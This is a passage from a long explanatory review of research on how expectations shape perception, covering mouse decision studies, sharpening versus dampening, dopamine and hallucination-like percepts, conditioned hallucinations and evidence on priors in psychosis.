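Because small studies with different tasks are hard to compare, some neuroscientists have pooled their efforts. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, analysed recordings from 139 mice that had learned the same task in the laboratories of one collaboration. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The patch appeared on the right 80 per cent of the time in some blocks and 20 per cent of the time in others, with each of these blocks lasting 20 to 100 trials. No cue marked the switch between them.

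On some trials the patch had no contrast, so the mice had to guess. They chose the rewarded side 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for a simulated observer that made the best possible estimate of the odds and chose in proportion to it. The researchers could decode that estimate from activity in 73 of 242 brain regions before the patch appeared. These regions included V1 and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. On the invisible trials, the decoded estimate also predicted which side the mouse would choose.

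This is strong evidence against the view that expectations enter only when the brain makes its decision, but much weaker evidence that they change what the mouse sees. The side where the patch was likely to appear was also the side worth attending to and likely to bring a reward. The mice had to choose a side on every trial, so a mouse's choice doesn't show that it saw a patch on that side.

Another collaboration is testing predictive processing itself. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* (Aizenbud, Westerberg and colleagues, 2025), a review with 50 authors, describes disagreements about which cortical layers signal errors and whether results from one species hold in another. According to The Transmitter, the group suspects that the cortex switches between several prediction mechanisms depending on the context. Its members designed an experiment to compare these mechanisms, and the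 Allen Institute began pilot recordings in April 2025.

### Sharpening and dampening

Even researchers who find an effect of expectation disagree about its direction. Suppose someone expects vertical stripes and then sees them. On the sharpening account, expectation quiets neurons that prefer other stimuli, such as horizontal stripes, so the expected stripes stand out more clearly. On the dampening account, it quiets the neurons that prefer vertical stripes, so unexpected things stand out. Either effect could reduce the total response by the same amount, so researchers can't tell from the total alone which account is right.

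| | Response of "vertical" neurons | Response of "horizontal" neurons | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Sharpening | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Dampening | 7 | 4 | 11 | 3 |

The total falls in both cases. A classifier depends on the difference between the groups, so it should identify expected stripes more accurately after sharpening and less accurately after dampening.

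The 2012 experiment by Kok and colleagues supported sharpening in V1. Recordings from higher visual areas in macaques supported dampening, because responses fell most in the neurons that most preferred the expected image. *Dampened sensory representations for expected input across the ventral visual stream* compared computer models of both mechanisms with fMRI data. Dampening fitted better than sharpening even in V1, which counts against the idea that early areas sharpen and later ones dampen.

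Press, Kok and Yon (2020) proposed that both happen, one after the other. In their opposing process theory, the brain first uses its prior knowledge to sharpen the expected stimulus, which gives it a quick and usually accurate percept. It then dampens what it expected, so anything surprising becomes more prominent. They drew partly on experiments in which people perceived expected events as more intense than unexpected ones about 50 milliseconds after the events appeared, but as less intense by 200 milliseconds.

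McDermott, de Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable dynamic effects of expectation during statistical learning*, tested the theory with EEG. They showed 31 people pairs of pictures in which the category of the first indicated the likely category of the second. No picture appeared twice, so repeated images could not explain the results. A classifier identified the category of expected pictures more accurately than that of unexpected ones between 123 and 180 milliseconds after they appeared, and the reverse was true between 280 and 296 milliseconds. Press, Kok and Yon had predicted this order.

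In the first quarter of the session, only the later effect (dampening) was significant, and in the second quarter, only the earlier effect (sharpening) was. The average over all trials therefore shows both effects in sequence, although few trials may have included both. McDermott and colleagues suggest that sharpening and dampening belong to different stages of learning as well as different moments in processing.

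The contradictory results may also come partly from the method. Hu and colleagues point out that a decoded signal could reflect neurons that represent predictions, neurons that represent errors, or a mixture. If predictive coding is right, an expectation could sharpen activity in the first group while dampening it in the second, and a study's result would depend on which group its recordings mainly picked up. That would explain the contradiction, but the theory would then be compatible with either result until researchers can record the two groups separately.

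### Confident false alarms in mice

Recordings can show that brain activity accompanies a false percept, but researchers have to change the activity to find out whether it causes the percept. They can do this far more precisely in animals than in people.

In *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, Schmack, Bosc and colleagues (2021) trained mice to choose one port if they heard a faint sound in background noise and another if they did not. Only a correct choice brought water, after an unpredictable delay. The mouse could give up and start again at any time, so a long wait suggested that it was confident in its choice. Schmack and colleagues counted it as a hallucination-like percept when a mouse reported a sound with high confidence though none had been played.

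Waiting time makes this a better measure than false alarms alone, because a mouse that was only guessing should soon give up. Among people who played a similar game, those who more often made confident false alarms also reported more hallucinations. In the workshop proceedings *Antibody-mediated autoimmunity in symptom-based disorders*, Schmack adds that these false alarms became more frequent when mice received ketamine, a drug that can cause psychosis-like experiences in people.

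The researchers then measured dopamine, a chemical messenger that scientists have long linked to psychosis. Dopamine levels in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, were higher before hallucination-like percepts. To test whether dopamine caused these percepts, the researchers used light to increase its release in the tail of the striatum. The mice made confident false alarms more often, and haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, reversed the effect. The research summary reprinted by Bownds (2021) attributes the result to a bias towards prior expectations over current sensory evidence. Adam Kepecs, the senior researcher, told WashU Medicine that higher baseline dopamine makes an individual rely more on prior beliefs.

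The experiment shows convincingly that dopamine can cause confident false alarms. It is weaker evidence that dopamine changes what the mouse hears, since a lower cutoff for reporting a sound could also make the mouse more confident. Evidence that barely exceeds a strict cutoff will comfortably exceed a lax one, even if the noise sounds the same. Dopamine is also important for reward, and *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* warns that expecting a reward can bias a choice without any true percept. A mouse that expects water more strongly might wait longer for it, whatever it heard.

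### Dopamine and the length of a tone

People can describe what they hear, but researchers can rarely intervene in their brains so directly. In *A Perceptual Inference Mechanism for Hallucinations Linked to Striatal Dopamine* (2018), Cassidy, Balsam and colleagues instead used an illusion of duration. Participants heard two to four tones, then a target tone that they had to reproduce. The target nearly always lasted 700 milliseconds, but the earlier tones could make it seem longer or shorter.

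The researchers varied both the average length of the earlier tones and how much they differed. Suppose the average is 900 milliseconds. If the tones are all similar, the listener's prior might be as precise as the signal, and the target would seem to last 800 milliseconds. If the tones vary widely, the prior should become less precise. With a quarter of the signal's precision, it would raise the estimate only to 740. A listener who still hears 800 has failed to weaken the prior when it became less reliable. Cassidy and colleagues mainly set out to measure this failure, rather than the overall size of the illusion.

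Among 16 unmedicated patients with schizophrenia, those with more severe hallucinations adjusted less to the varied tones. The correlation was 0.70 after the researchers allowed for other symptoms and the general strength of the illusion. Other symptoms showed no such relation. A separate control task suggested that the earlier tones did not simply affect how people made the timed response.

Cassidy and colleagues also measured how readily each person's striatum released dopamine. They injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors and gave participants amphetamine, which triggers dopamine release. The released dopamine pushes the tracer off the receptors, so more displaced tracer means more dopamine was released. Among the 18 patients and healthy volunteers with usable measurements, those who released more dopamine adjusted less to the varied tones, with a correlation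 of about 0.56.

According to the paper's summary, amphetamine could induce this bias, but the evidence is mixed. The drug had no significant overall effect across the 23 people who did the task before and after taking it. The adjustment shrank only in people who had adjusted a lot beforehand. Cassidy and colleagues argue that the others' adjustment was already too small to shrink further. The drop may also have occurred because people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average on a second test. The researchers reject this explanation because people who scored low at first did not score significantly higher the second time, but the groups were small.

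The mouse and human studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Researchers changed dopamine directly in the mice but could not ask them what they experienced. In the human study, people reproduced what they had heard, but the evidence was mostly correlational. Neither study involved anything like a voice. Someone who hears a tone as a tenth of a second too long is misperceiving a real sound, and explaining how a person hears a sentence spoken in an empty room requires a much larger effect or some further process.

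It is also uncertain how far the finding extends beyond psychosis. An abnormal adjustment was associated with more severe hallucinations, but not with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. In a separate group of 30 healthy volunteers, Cassidy and colleagues found no significant relation between the adjustment and scores on a questionnaire about hallucination-like experiences. The correlation was 0.21, in the same direction as in the patients, but with so few people they could not establish that it was weaker.

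## Hallucinations produced by training and suggestion

In the early 1940s the American psychologist D. G. Ellson repeatedly presented people with a light and a tone together. When he then showed the light alone, some still said they heard the tone. Researchers now call such a report a conditioned hallucination, after the conditioning that taught Pavlov's dogs to salivate at the sound of a bell. The term implies that people hear something, which critics dispute.

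*Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* describes other early experiments of this kind, which gave very different results. Kelly found no sign that a tone could make people see the colour it had accompanied. Howells used a similar method but told participants that they would keep their jobs only if they judged the colours accurately, and he got more false reports. The threat may have changed what they saw, or only what they were willing to report. In a later study by Warburton and colleagues, up to 95 per cent of participants reported an absent stimulus at least once.

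Rats, which don't try to please an experimenter, show a related effect. Holland first taught rats that a tone meant sugar water, then played the tone and gave them a drug that made them ill. Afterwards they drank less sugar water, although they had never had it together with the drug. Apparently the tone evoked a representation of the sugar, which the rats linked with feeling ill. A memory of sugar might have been enough for this, so the result doesn't show that they tasted it when they heard the tone.

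### A checkerboard and a faint tone

Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, revived Ellson's method and added a brain scanner and a mathematical model of learning. They recruited 59 people in four groups. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, and 14 had a similar illness but heard none. Another 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and explained their voices in metaphysical terms. The last 15 had neither voices nor a diagnosis. Comparing the groups let the researchers separate the effects of hearing voices from those of being ill.

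Participants listened for a 1,000-hertz tone in white noise, a steady hiss. A computer first adjusted the tone's volume to find the level at which each person reported hearing it 75 per cent of the time. The researchers used the results to work out the quieter levels at which the person should report it 50 and 25 per cent of the time.

The main task had 12 blocks of 30 trials, and a checkerboard appeared on every trial. At first the checkerboard usually came with a tone at the 75 per cent level, so participants learned to expect one. As the session went on, the louder tones became rarer, and fainter tones and silent trials became more common. After each trial, participants pressed a button to say whether they had heard a tone, and held it down longer if they were more confident.

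All four groups sometimes reported a tone on silent trials. People who heard voices made these false reports more often and more confidently, whether or not they were ill. The number of false reports and people's confidence in them both increased with the severity of their hallucinations outside the laboratory. The groups differed only on silent trials and trials with the faintest tones.

In a later pilot study, *The Role of Affect and Priors in the Generation of Hallucinations*, Friesen, Labilloy and colleagues (2025) used a shorter task with spoken words such as "joy" and "hate". The 12 patients had early psychosis or a high risk of it, and had recently had auditory hallucinations or similar experiences. They reported a word on 18.7 per cent of silent trials, compared with 12.0 per cent for the 15 controls. The difference was significant in the first session but not when the researchers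 averaged both sessions.

### What the fitted model estimated

To explain the false reports, Powers and colleagues fitted a model called the hierarchical Gaussian filter to each person's answers. It describes a learner who estimates three things: whether a tone is present on this trial, how reliably the checkerboard predicts a tone, and how quickly that relation is changing. After every trial, the learner uses the prediction error to revise these estimates.

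The model also estimates how heavily each person weights the prior relative to the evidence. A weight of 1 means they count equally, and a higher weight favours the prior. Suppose the checkerboard has led someone to expect a tone with 60 per cent probability, but the trial is silent, so the evidence counts as 0. With a prior weight of 1, the person's belief that a tone was present is 30 per cent. With a weight of 3 it is 45 per cent, and with a weight of one third it is 15 per cent. The model then converts this belief into a probability of answering "yes".

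The fitted prior weight was higher in people who heard voices, with or without a psychotic illness. They also had stronger beliefs that a tone was present and that the checkerboard predicted it. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the relation between checkerboard and tone was changing. The groups did not differ in the final step, from belief to answer, and Powers and colleagues concluded that the difference lay in perception.

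That conclusion depends on how the model treats the final step. *Evidence for Reduced Sensory Precision and Increased Reliance on Priors* (Benrimoh, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes this part of the model as an estimate of how erratically a person turns beliefs into answers. It has no separate parameter for a general tendency to say "yes", so if someone says "yes" whenever they are in doubt, that habit will probably show up in the results as a strong prior.

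The fitted weight is also only a ratio, so it can't distinguish a precise prior from imprecise hearing, as Benrimoh and colleagues point out. It isn't very stable either. When Friesen and colleagues tested 20 people twice, at least a month apart, the two sessions agreed at 0.66 for the rate of false reports but only 0.18 for the weight, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The rate of false reports may therefore be a more reliable measure than the weight that is supposed to explain it.

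### Guessing, complying or hearing

People listening for a very faint tone in noise are often unsure whether they heard it, so some of their "yes" answers may be guesses. Some researchers reply that a habit of guessing "yes" should increase reports at every volume, whereas people who hallucinate reported more tones only when the tone was absent or barely audible. The threshold procedure weakens this reply. Suppose two people hear equally well, but one needs less evidence to say "yes", and so reports a tone on 23 per cent of silent trials instead of 12. At the same volume, this person would also report more of the real tones, about 87 per cent instead of 75. But the procedure lowers the volume for this person until they also report 75 per cent. The two will then give similar answers to the louder tones and differ mainly on the silent trials, much as the groups did in 2017.

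Benrimoh and colleagues have a better reply. If hallucination-prone people say "yes" too readily, the procedure should give them quieter tones, but in their online study of 88 people it gave them louder ones. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) found no relation between thresholds and proneness to hallucinate in a larger study, *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*. A general readiness to say "yes" is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could still contribute if these people also find the tones harder to hear. In the 2017 experiment, voice-hearers were worse at telling tones from silence and also needed less evidence to say "yes".

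Confidence ratings offer another way to separate hearing from guessing. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* accepts that many false alarms are not hallucinations, but treats confident ones as good candidates because people who hallucinate are usually convinced by what they hear. The voice-hearers in the 2017 study were more confident in their false reports, as were the hallucination-prone people tested by Martin and colleagues. In the study by Benrimoh and colleagues, however, hallucination-prone people were less confident overall, both when they reported the most audible words and when they said they had heard nothing. High confidence is also compatible with a lax cutoff, as in the experiments on mice.

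Participants might also say "yes" because they think the experimenter wants them to. The brain scans are the best evidence against this. Powers and colleagues located the areas of auditory cortex that responded to real tones, and found that on silent trials these areas were more active when people said "yes" than when they said "no". Someone who hears nothing and presses "yes" to be helpful should not show this extra activity. Several other regions that were active during false reports resembled those that a meta-analysis had linked to hearing voices.

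The scans don't show that the checkerboard caused the activity. Auditory cortex is never completely quiet, and even people with no particular expectation are most likely to say "yes" when the noise happens to resemble a tone. Haarsma and colleagues found that false percepts of stripes apparently arose this way, and that the cue contributed very little. Imagining a tone might also activate the auditory cortex. Although voice-hearers gave more false reports, their brain activity during these reports did not differ significantly from other people's.

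The checkerboard appeared on every trial, so there were no silent trials without it to show how often participants would have reported a tone anyway. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* describes the conditioning studies as consistent evidence that hallucination-prone people rely more on what the task has taught them. But it also cites work suggesting that such people have a general expectation of hearing speech in noise, regardless of training. That expectation would still be a strong prior, but the training would not have produced it.

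### Later versions of the experiment

*Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility* (Kafadar, Fisher and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest comparison of people who hallucinate (249) with people who do not (209). False reports were related to how often a person had hallucinated at their worst, but more closely to how often they had hallucinated recently. When 40 of those who hallucinated repeated the task, their false reports and fitted prior weights had changed along with the frequency of their hallucinations. The effect therefore seems to reflect a person's current state more than a permanent disposition.

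This could explain some of the instability that Friesen and colleagues found, since a measure that follows symptoms should change when the symptoms change. But the controls had no such symptoms, and their prior weights in the first session were unrelated to those in the second. The second session included only 13 controls and 7 patients, so these figures are rough.

Benrimoh and colleagues replaced the tone with a voice speaking a nonsense word, such as "dob" or "yag". People who had recently had hallucinatory experiences again gave more false reports and had higher prior weights. People who were generally prone to hallucinate also gave more false reports, but did not have higher prior weights. They needed louder words and were less sure of their answers, which the researchers interpret as a sign of imprecise hearing. *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal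 hallucinations*, which also used speech, instead found fewer false reports among hallucination-prone people, though the statistical evidence was uncertain.

People with synaesthesia are a useful comparison because they regularly have sensations with no outside source, such as always experiencing the letter A as red. In *The mechanisms underlying conditioning of phantom percepts*, del Rio, Kafadar and colleagues (2024) expected them to behave like people who hallucinate. In the version with tones, 66 synaesthetes reported hearing tones that were not played about as often as hallucinating people had in earlier research. But they also reported more tones than 92 controls at every other volume, by a similar margin, although the tones played to them were quieter on average.

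The fitted model also explained the synaesthetes' reports differently. As the tones became rarer, the synaesthetes kept expecting a tone with the checkerboard for longer than the controls did. There was no convincing evidence that they gave this expectation more weight relative to what they heard, though the test could not rule it out. If the model is right, two people can report the same number of absent tones for different reasons, and only one of them needs to give the expectation unusually high weight.

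Many theorists think that threatening experiences create rigid priors, which might explain why hallucinations after trauma are so persistent. Martin and colleagues tested whether a threatening cue would strengthen the effect by replacing the checkerboard with photographs of spiders for 218 people and flowers for 229. The spiders did not significantly change the overall rate of false reports or the fitted prior weight, even in people who feared spiders.

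Among people who saw spiders, the more fearful seemed to give more false reports in the early and middle parts of the session and fewer towards the end, when the pictures no longer reliably predicted tones. Martin and colleagues suggest that personally threatening pictures make people learn and unlearn an association faster, which is the opposite of a rigid prior. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the effect on the number of false reports was only just significant. The study otherwise supports the 2017 result, since hallucination-prone people gave more false reports, were more confident about them and had higher prior weights. Anxious people showed the reverse on all three measures.

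Looking at pictures of spiders is a mild threat, and stronger stress may have a different effect. Friesen and colleagues gave some participants impossibly hard arithmetic and told them they were doing badly, or showed them distressing pictures with music. Prior weights were higher in these sessions than in calmer ones, but the increase in false reports was not quite significant. The researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they ran, so the results justify a larger study but can't yet be relied on.

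Their pilot also shows how the task can miss real hallucinations. One patient heard voices yelling in the white noise, as she did at home when her bathroom radiator made a similar sound, and the voices distracted her from listening for the word. The two patients whose symptoms returned during the experiment gave very few false reports, so their scores were low.

### "White Christmas"

Some researchers have used instructions in place of training. In 1964 the hypnosis researchers Theodore Barber and David Calverley told volunteers to close their eyes and hear a record of the song "White Christmas", although no record was playing. About half said they had heard it clearly, but only about one in twenty believed a record had been playing. Volunteers could easily take an instruction to hear a song as an instruction to imagine it, and most apparently knew the music came from their own minds.

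In 2001, Merckelbach and van de Ven asked 44 students to listen to white noise and press a button whenever they believed they heard Bing Crosby's recording of "White Christmas". The recording never played, but 14 students pressed the button at least once. These students did not score higher than the others on a measure of sensitivity to social demands, so compliance is not an obvious explanation.

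Merckelbach and van de Ven doubted that the students had hallucinated. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* explains that the best predictor of these reports was fantasy proneness, a tendency to become deeply absorbed in imagination, rather than a disposition to hallucinate. The two researchers suggested that fantasy-prone people readily claim odd experiences, including ones they haven't had. This would also cast doubt on surveys in which many healthy people say they hallucinate. But the result is also compatible with a real experience. The psychologist Richard Bentall has argued that fantasy-prone people are worse at judging whether something came from the world or from their own minds. If so, some of the students imagined the song and mistook it for a recording.

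Hypnosis makes compliance harder to exclude, because a hypnotised person knows what the hypnotist wants. One attempt at an objective test relied on the jerking eye movements people make when they watch a moving pattern, such as scenery from a train. Evans, Reich and Orne (1972), in *Optokinetic nystagmus, eye movements, and hypnotically induced hallucinations*, found that some deeply hypnotised people made these movements when they hallucinated a suitable pattern. But people pretending to be hypnotised could also make them deliberately, and some people who experienced convincing hallucinations made eye movements that did not match what they said they saw. The test therefore could not distinguish genuine hallucinations from pretence.

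Social pressure can also discourage people from reporting hallucinations. Orne (1962), in *Hypnotically Induced Hallucinations*, observed that people tend to play down or deny them because others regard them as a sign of madness. A student who wants to seem sensible may not admit to hearing something, so the number of false reports could understate how many students hallucinated as well as overstate it.

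### From a faint tone to a figure

The trained percepts are simple and familiar, like the dots and stripes that people falsely reported. Most participants were listening for a single tone or a short word, so quiet that they would often have missed a real one. In their 2024 synaesthesia study, del Rio and colleagues did not ask participants what the absent tones they reported hearing were like, and acknowledge that they can't be sure how vivid these experiences were.

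Visual versions have been less successful. In the same study, del Rio and colleagues paired a ring-shaped striped pattern with a faint pink tint. Participants falsely reported the tint less often than the tone. Synaesthetes did so no more often than controls, although most of them see colours that are not there in everyday life. Martin and colleagues originally planned to use a tone as the cue and a picture of a spider as the target, but abandoned the design because they could not produce a conditioning effect even in the control group.

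"White Christmas" resembles a strange sighting more than the tone does in some respects. The song is long and meaningful, and people reported hearing it after a single instruction, without any training. But the evidence that they heard anything is weaker than for the tone, and they already knew the song well enough to replay it in their heads. A witness who describes an unfamiliar craft or being has no such memory to replay.

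The larger difference between hearing a tone in noise and seeing a figure in a field is how clear the sensory evidence is. White noise with a very faint tone in it sounds almost the same as white noise alone, so a modest expectation can be enough to make someone hear a tone that isn't there. But an empty field in daylight looks very different from the same field with a person standing in it. To make a witness see a figure there, a prior would have to outweigh a precise signal at every point where the figure seems to hide the grass, for as long as the witness kept looking.

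## Comparisons of people who do and do not hallucinate

Some people hear whole sentences in a quiet room or see strangers who are not there, even in broad daylight. If strong priors cause these experiences, such people should rely on expectation more than others do, even in laboratory tasks unrelated to their hallucinations. Researchers have looked for this difference mostly in people with schizophrenia and other forms of psychosis, in which a person has hallucinations, delusions (fixed false beliefs) or both. The results conflict, because patients seem to rely on their priors too much in some tasks and too little in others.

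### Signs of stronger priors

*Shift toward prior knowledge confers a perceptual advantage in early psychosis*, published by Teufel and colleagues in 2015, reported one of the best-known results for strong priors. Seeing the original photographs helped people with early psychotic symptoms interpret two-tone Mooney images more than it helped healthy volunteers. The patients took no medication, and their symptoms were too mild for a diagnosis. The study tested 18 patients and 16 volunteers, according to ScienceAlert's *New study says we all hallucinate but in different ways*. A second study tested 40 healthy people, and PsyPost's *How hallucinations emerge from trying to make sense of an ambiguous world* reports that those more prone to psychosis also gained more from seeing the photographs.

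The groups were small, but the patients did better than the volunteers. Distraction, fatigue or low motivation, which can make patients do badly in an experiment, cannot explain that result.

In another test, participants look at two-tone pictures of faces and say whether they see a face in each. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* reports that 37 people at high risk of psychosis saw more faces than 29 controls. The difference was large for upright faces (0.89 standard deviations) and smaller and not quite significant for upside-down ones (0.49). The researchers had expected the opposite. But every picture contained a face, so people who were more inclined to say "yes" would have produced the same result.

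In *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content*, a study of more than 800 adolescents and young adults, those at high risk of psychosis reported more faces and speech in degraded pictures and recordings. The researchers favour a strong prior for faces and voices as the explanation, but they can't rule out others. *Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals* (Stuke, Kress and colleagues, 2021) linked a similar prior to psychosis-proneness in 39 healthy people.

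The 2026 study *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* looked more closely at where the expectation comes from. In its first experiment, 92 people listened online to distorted words. The researchers had made half of the words unintelligible by swapping their high and low frequencies. The more hallucination-prone half of the group was worse at telling the two kinds apart, with a d′ of 1.57 at the clearest level, compared with 1.88 for the others. They also needed less evidence to report a word, with a criterion of −0.22 compared with 0.02.

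In the second experiment, 98 people heard a very distorted word and either typed a guess or read a word on the screen that they believed came from a speech-recognition program that sometimes made mistakes. They then heard a word five times, more clearly each time. The researchers wanted guesses and written words to be right equally often, but people's guesses were almost always wrong, so on half of the guessing trials the computer switched to playing the word the person had typed.

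People who were more prone to hallucinate stayed closer to their own wrong guesses as the speech became clearer. Correct written words also helped them less. If they gave too much weight to every prior, the written words should have helped them more, as the photographs helped Teufel's patients. Perhaps a photograph is more convincing than a word from an unreliable program. The effects were also small. Someone one standard deviation above average in proneness to hallucinate gave answers about 0.04 closer to the wrong guess, on a scale from −1 to 1. People may also repeat a guess because they are reluctant to give up an answer, whatever they hear.

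### Signs of weaker priors

The classic evidence against the strong-priors account is that people with schizophrenia experience a weaker hollow-mask illusion. This too is an advantage, since they see the mask more accurately. *Hughes's Reverspectives*, a study of paintings that create a similar illusion of reversed depth, traces the finding to work by Emrich in 1989.

The effect isn't specific to psychosis, since people with anxiety are also less susceptible to the hollow mask, according to *State anxiety influences P300 and P600 event-related potentials over parietal regions*. It also doesn't extend to every illusion. *A review of abnormalities in the perception of visual illusions in schizophrenia* found reduced susceptibility in most studies, but the findings varied. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. One team tested 40 patients and found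 a weaker illusion only in the 12 with disorganised symptoms, such as muddled thought and speech. Another found no difference between 30 patients and 23 healthy people. If weaker illusions are linked to disorganised thinking, they may have little to do with hallucinations.

*The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* brings together other evidence for weak priors. People normally feel a sensation less strongly when they produce it themselves, because they can predict it, but this reduction is smaller in psychosis. Patients are also worse at following a smoothly moving target with their eyes but better at tracking it when it changes course unpredictably, as would be expected if they relied less on predicting its path. In one study, patients whose brains dampened predictable touch less had more severe hallucinations, which links weak priors to hallucinations themselves as well as to the diagnosis.

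### No clear difference on average

Other studies have found little difference in either direction. *No evidence for abnormal priors in early vision in schizophrenia*, by Kaliuzhna, Stein and colleagues, examined expectations that affect how people see brightness, length and movement.

Rohe, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals*, tested 17 patients with schizophrenia and 23 healthy people. Participants saw one to four flashes while hearing one to four beeps, and reported either how many flashes they saw or how many beeps they heard. Hearing is more precise than vision for timing, so people often see two flashes when two beeps accompany one flash. Ideally, people would combine the two senses when the numbers are close and keep them apart when the numbers differ so much that the flashes and beeps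 probably have separate causes.

Both groups did this, and the beeps and flashes influenced each other about equally in patients and controls. The data supported no difference about five times as strongly as a difference. Based on the fitted model, patients seemed to give slightly too much weight to their prior expectation of how many flashes or beeps there would be. But the patients were taking medication and had few psychotic symptoms at the time, so the study provides little evidence about people who are actively hallucinating.

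A meta-analysis of perceptual-task studies published from 2005 to October 2024 combined 34 results from 904 patients and 1,039 healthy controls. On average, the groups' reliance on priors differed by only 0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.27 to 0.34). For ten of the results, from 370 patients, the average correlation between reliance on priors and the severity of hallucinations was 0.04, far below the 0.70 that Cassidy and colleagues found among 16 patients in a study of dopamine.

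This is strong evidence against the idea that psychosis makes people rely too much on priors in general. It is weaker evidence about hallucinations, because the interval for that correlation, −0.28 to 0.36, is wide enough to include a moderate correlation. An average near zero can also result from real effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

Studies of the general population disagree too, even with larger samples. *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis* tested 363 people and then another 782. Those with more psychotic-like experiences relied more on current sensory information and were less certain about both the prior and the evidence. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* instead reports that people more prone to psychosis gave less weight to the evidence and more to explicit cues.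 The researchers conclude that the pattern depends on the task and the source of the prior.

### Different levels of the hierarchy

The most popular way to reconcile these findings, used in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* and elsewhere, is to propose that strong high-level priors compensate for weak low-level ones. Patients could then see the hollow mask as hollow and still hear voices that fit their beliefs.

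This proposal was meant to explain existing results, but it also predicts that the same patients should have weak priors in one task and strong priors in another. *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* tested this with 30 people who had recently had a first episode of psychosis, 29 at high risk of psychosis and 32 controls. They listened to blends of "ba" and "da" and said which sound was stronger. After each answer, the computer shifted the blend towards the other sound, until it found the point at which the person kept switching between answers.

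In the low-level task, participants watched a face mouthing "ba" or "da". The lip movements shifted the switching point by 0.37 of the full range in controls, 0.28 in people at risk and 0.44 in first-episode patients. In the high-level task, participants had learned that the letters "BA" or "DA" predicted the matching sound. The letters had a much smaller effect, about 0.07 on average, but it was 0.64 standard deviations larger in first-episode patients than in controls.

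The results supported the high-level part of the prediction but not the low-level part. First-episode patients were expected to rely less on lip movements than controls did, but they relied on them slightly more, though not significantly so. The high-level result also has a weakness, because participants had to say which sound they expected before they heard it, and some may have stuck to that answer. It is debatable whether lip movements are a prior, because they arrive together with the sound and could equally count as a second sensory signal.

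Sorting the meta-analysis's tasks into low and high levels made no difference to the results. A more detailed hierarchy might still explain the results better, but researchers would have to decide which level a task belongs to before seeing how patients perform. Litwin and Miłkowski's objection about faces shows that theorists don't agree on this even for the hollow mask.

### Different symptoms

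A diagnosis of schizophrenia covers people with very different experiences, so another possibility is that strong priors go with hallucinations and weak ones with delusions. *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs Are Associated With Shifts Toward Different Types* tested this in healthy people using two-tone pictures of human figures. People more prone to hallucinations than to delusions made better use of what they had learned about the pictures, especially for fine detail, where the effect was very large (1.41 standard deviations). Those more prone to delusions could tell roughly where a figure was but judged its exact outline poorly.

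The conditioning experiment by Powers and colleagues fits this proposal, because the people who heard voices gave high weight to their priors whether or not they were ill. The proposal also explains why comparing all patients with all healthy people might show no difference. If the proposal is right, reliance on priors should rise with hallucinations and not with delusions.

Attempts to confirm this have had mixed results. In the noisy-speech study, only hallucination-proneness predicted how well people told speech from nonsense and how readily they reported a word. But people prone to delusions stuck to their own guesses too. In the "ba" and "da" experiment, first-episode patients with more perceptual abnormalities were less influenced by lip movements, the opposite of what the proposal implies for a perceptual prior. That result was exploratory and came from 30 people, but the near-zero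 average correlation with hallucinations in the meta-analysis is harder to dismiss.

### Different stages of illness

Priors might also change as psychosis develops. *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* tested the idea that people at risk have weak low-level priors, and that strong high-level priors emerge later, along with delusions. As predicted, the letters influenced first-episode patients more than people at risk, who did not differ from controls. But the study compared separate groups rather than following the same people over time. The groups also differed in medication, with 17 of the first-episode patients taking antipsychotics compared with only 3 of those at risk.

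Two-tone faces show the reverse pattern. *Increased face detection responses on the mooney faces test* points out that people at risk see more faces than controls, whereas several studies have found that people with established schizophrenia see fewer. A straightforward reading is that the prior is strong at first and weakens later. A theory in which priors only grow stronger, or only grow weaker, can't explain both results.

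Some differences may depend more on a person's current state than on how far the illness has progressed. According to *A neural model of modified excitation/inhibition and feedback levels in schizophrenia*, patients are less susceptible to the Ebbinghaus illusion when acutely ill but about as susceptible as other people once they recover. Susceptibility to reversed-depth illusions also returns towards normal with treatment. If low-level priors recover in this way, a study's result will depend on when it tests its patients.

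The order in which symptoms appear is a better test, because different versions of the theory predict different orders. In the model of Powers and colleagues, delusions should come before hallucinations. *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* instead describes odd perceptions coming first, with delusions often developing to explain them. Neuroscience News reports a study in which delusions usually came before hallucinations. This favours the model of Powers and colleagues, though theories that don't involve priors could predict the same order.

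Few studies have followed patients over time. *Research Points to New Therapies to Lessen the Severity of Delusions* (2026) describes one in which people recovering from an acute episode came to expect a less changeable world as their delusions improved. This finding concerns delusions and a prior about how quickly things change, so it can't settle whether people who hallucinate have strong priors about what they see or hear. The review *Predictive processing accounts of psychosis* (2026) calls for more research of this kind, and for standard tasks to make the results comparable.

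### Simulating the candidates

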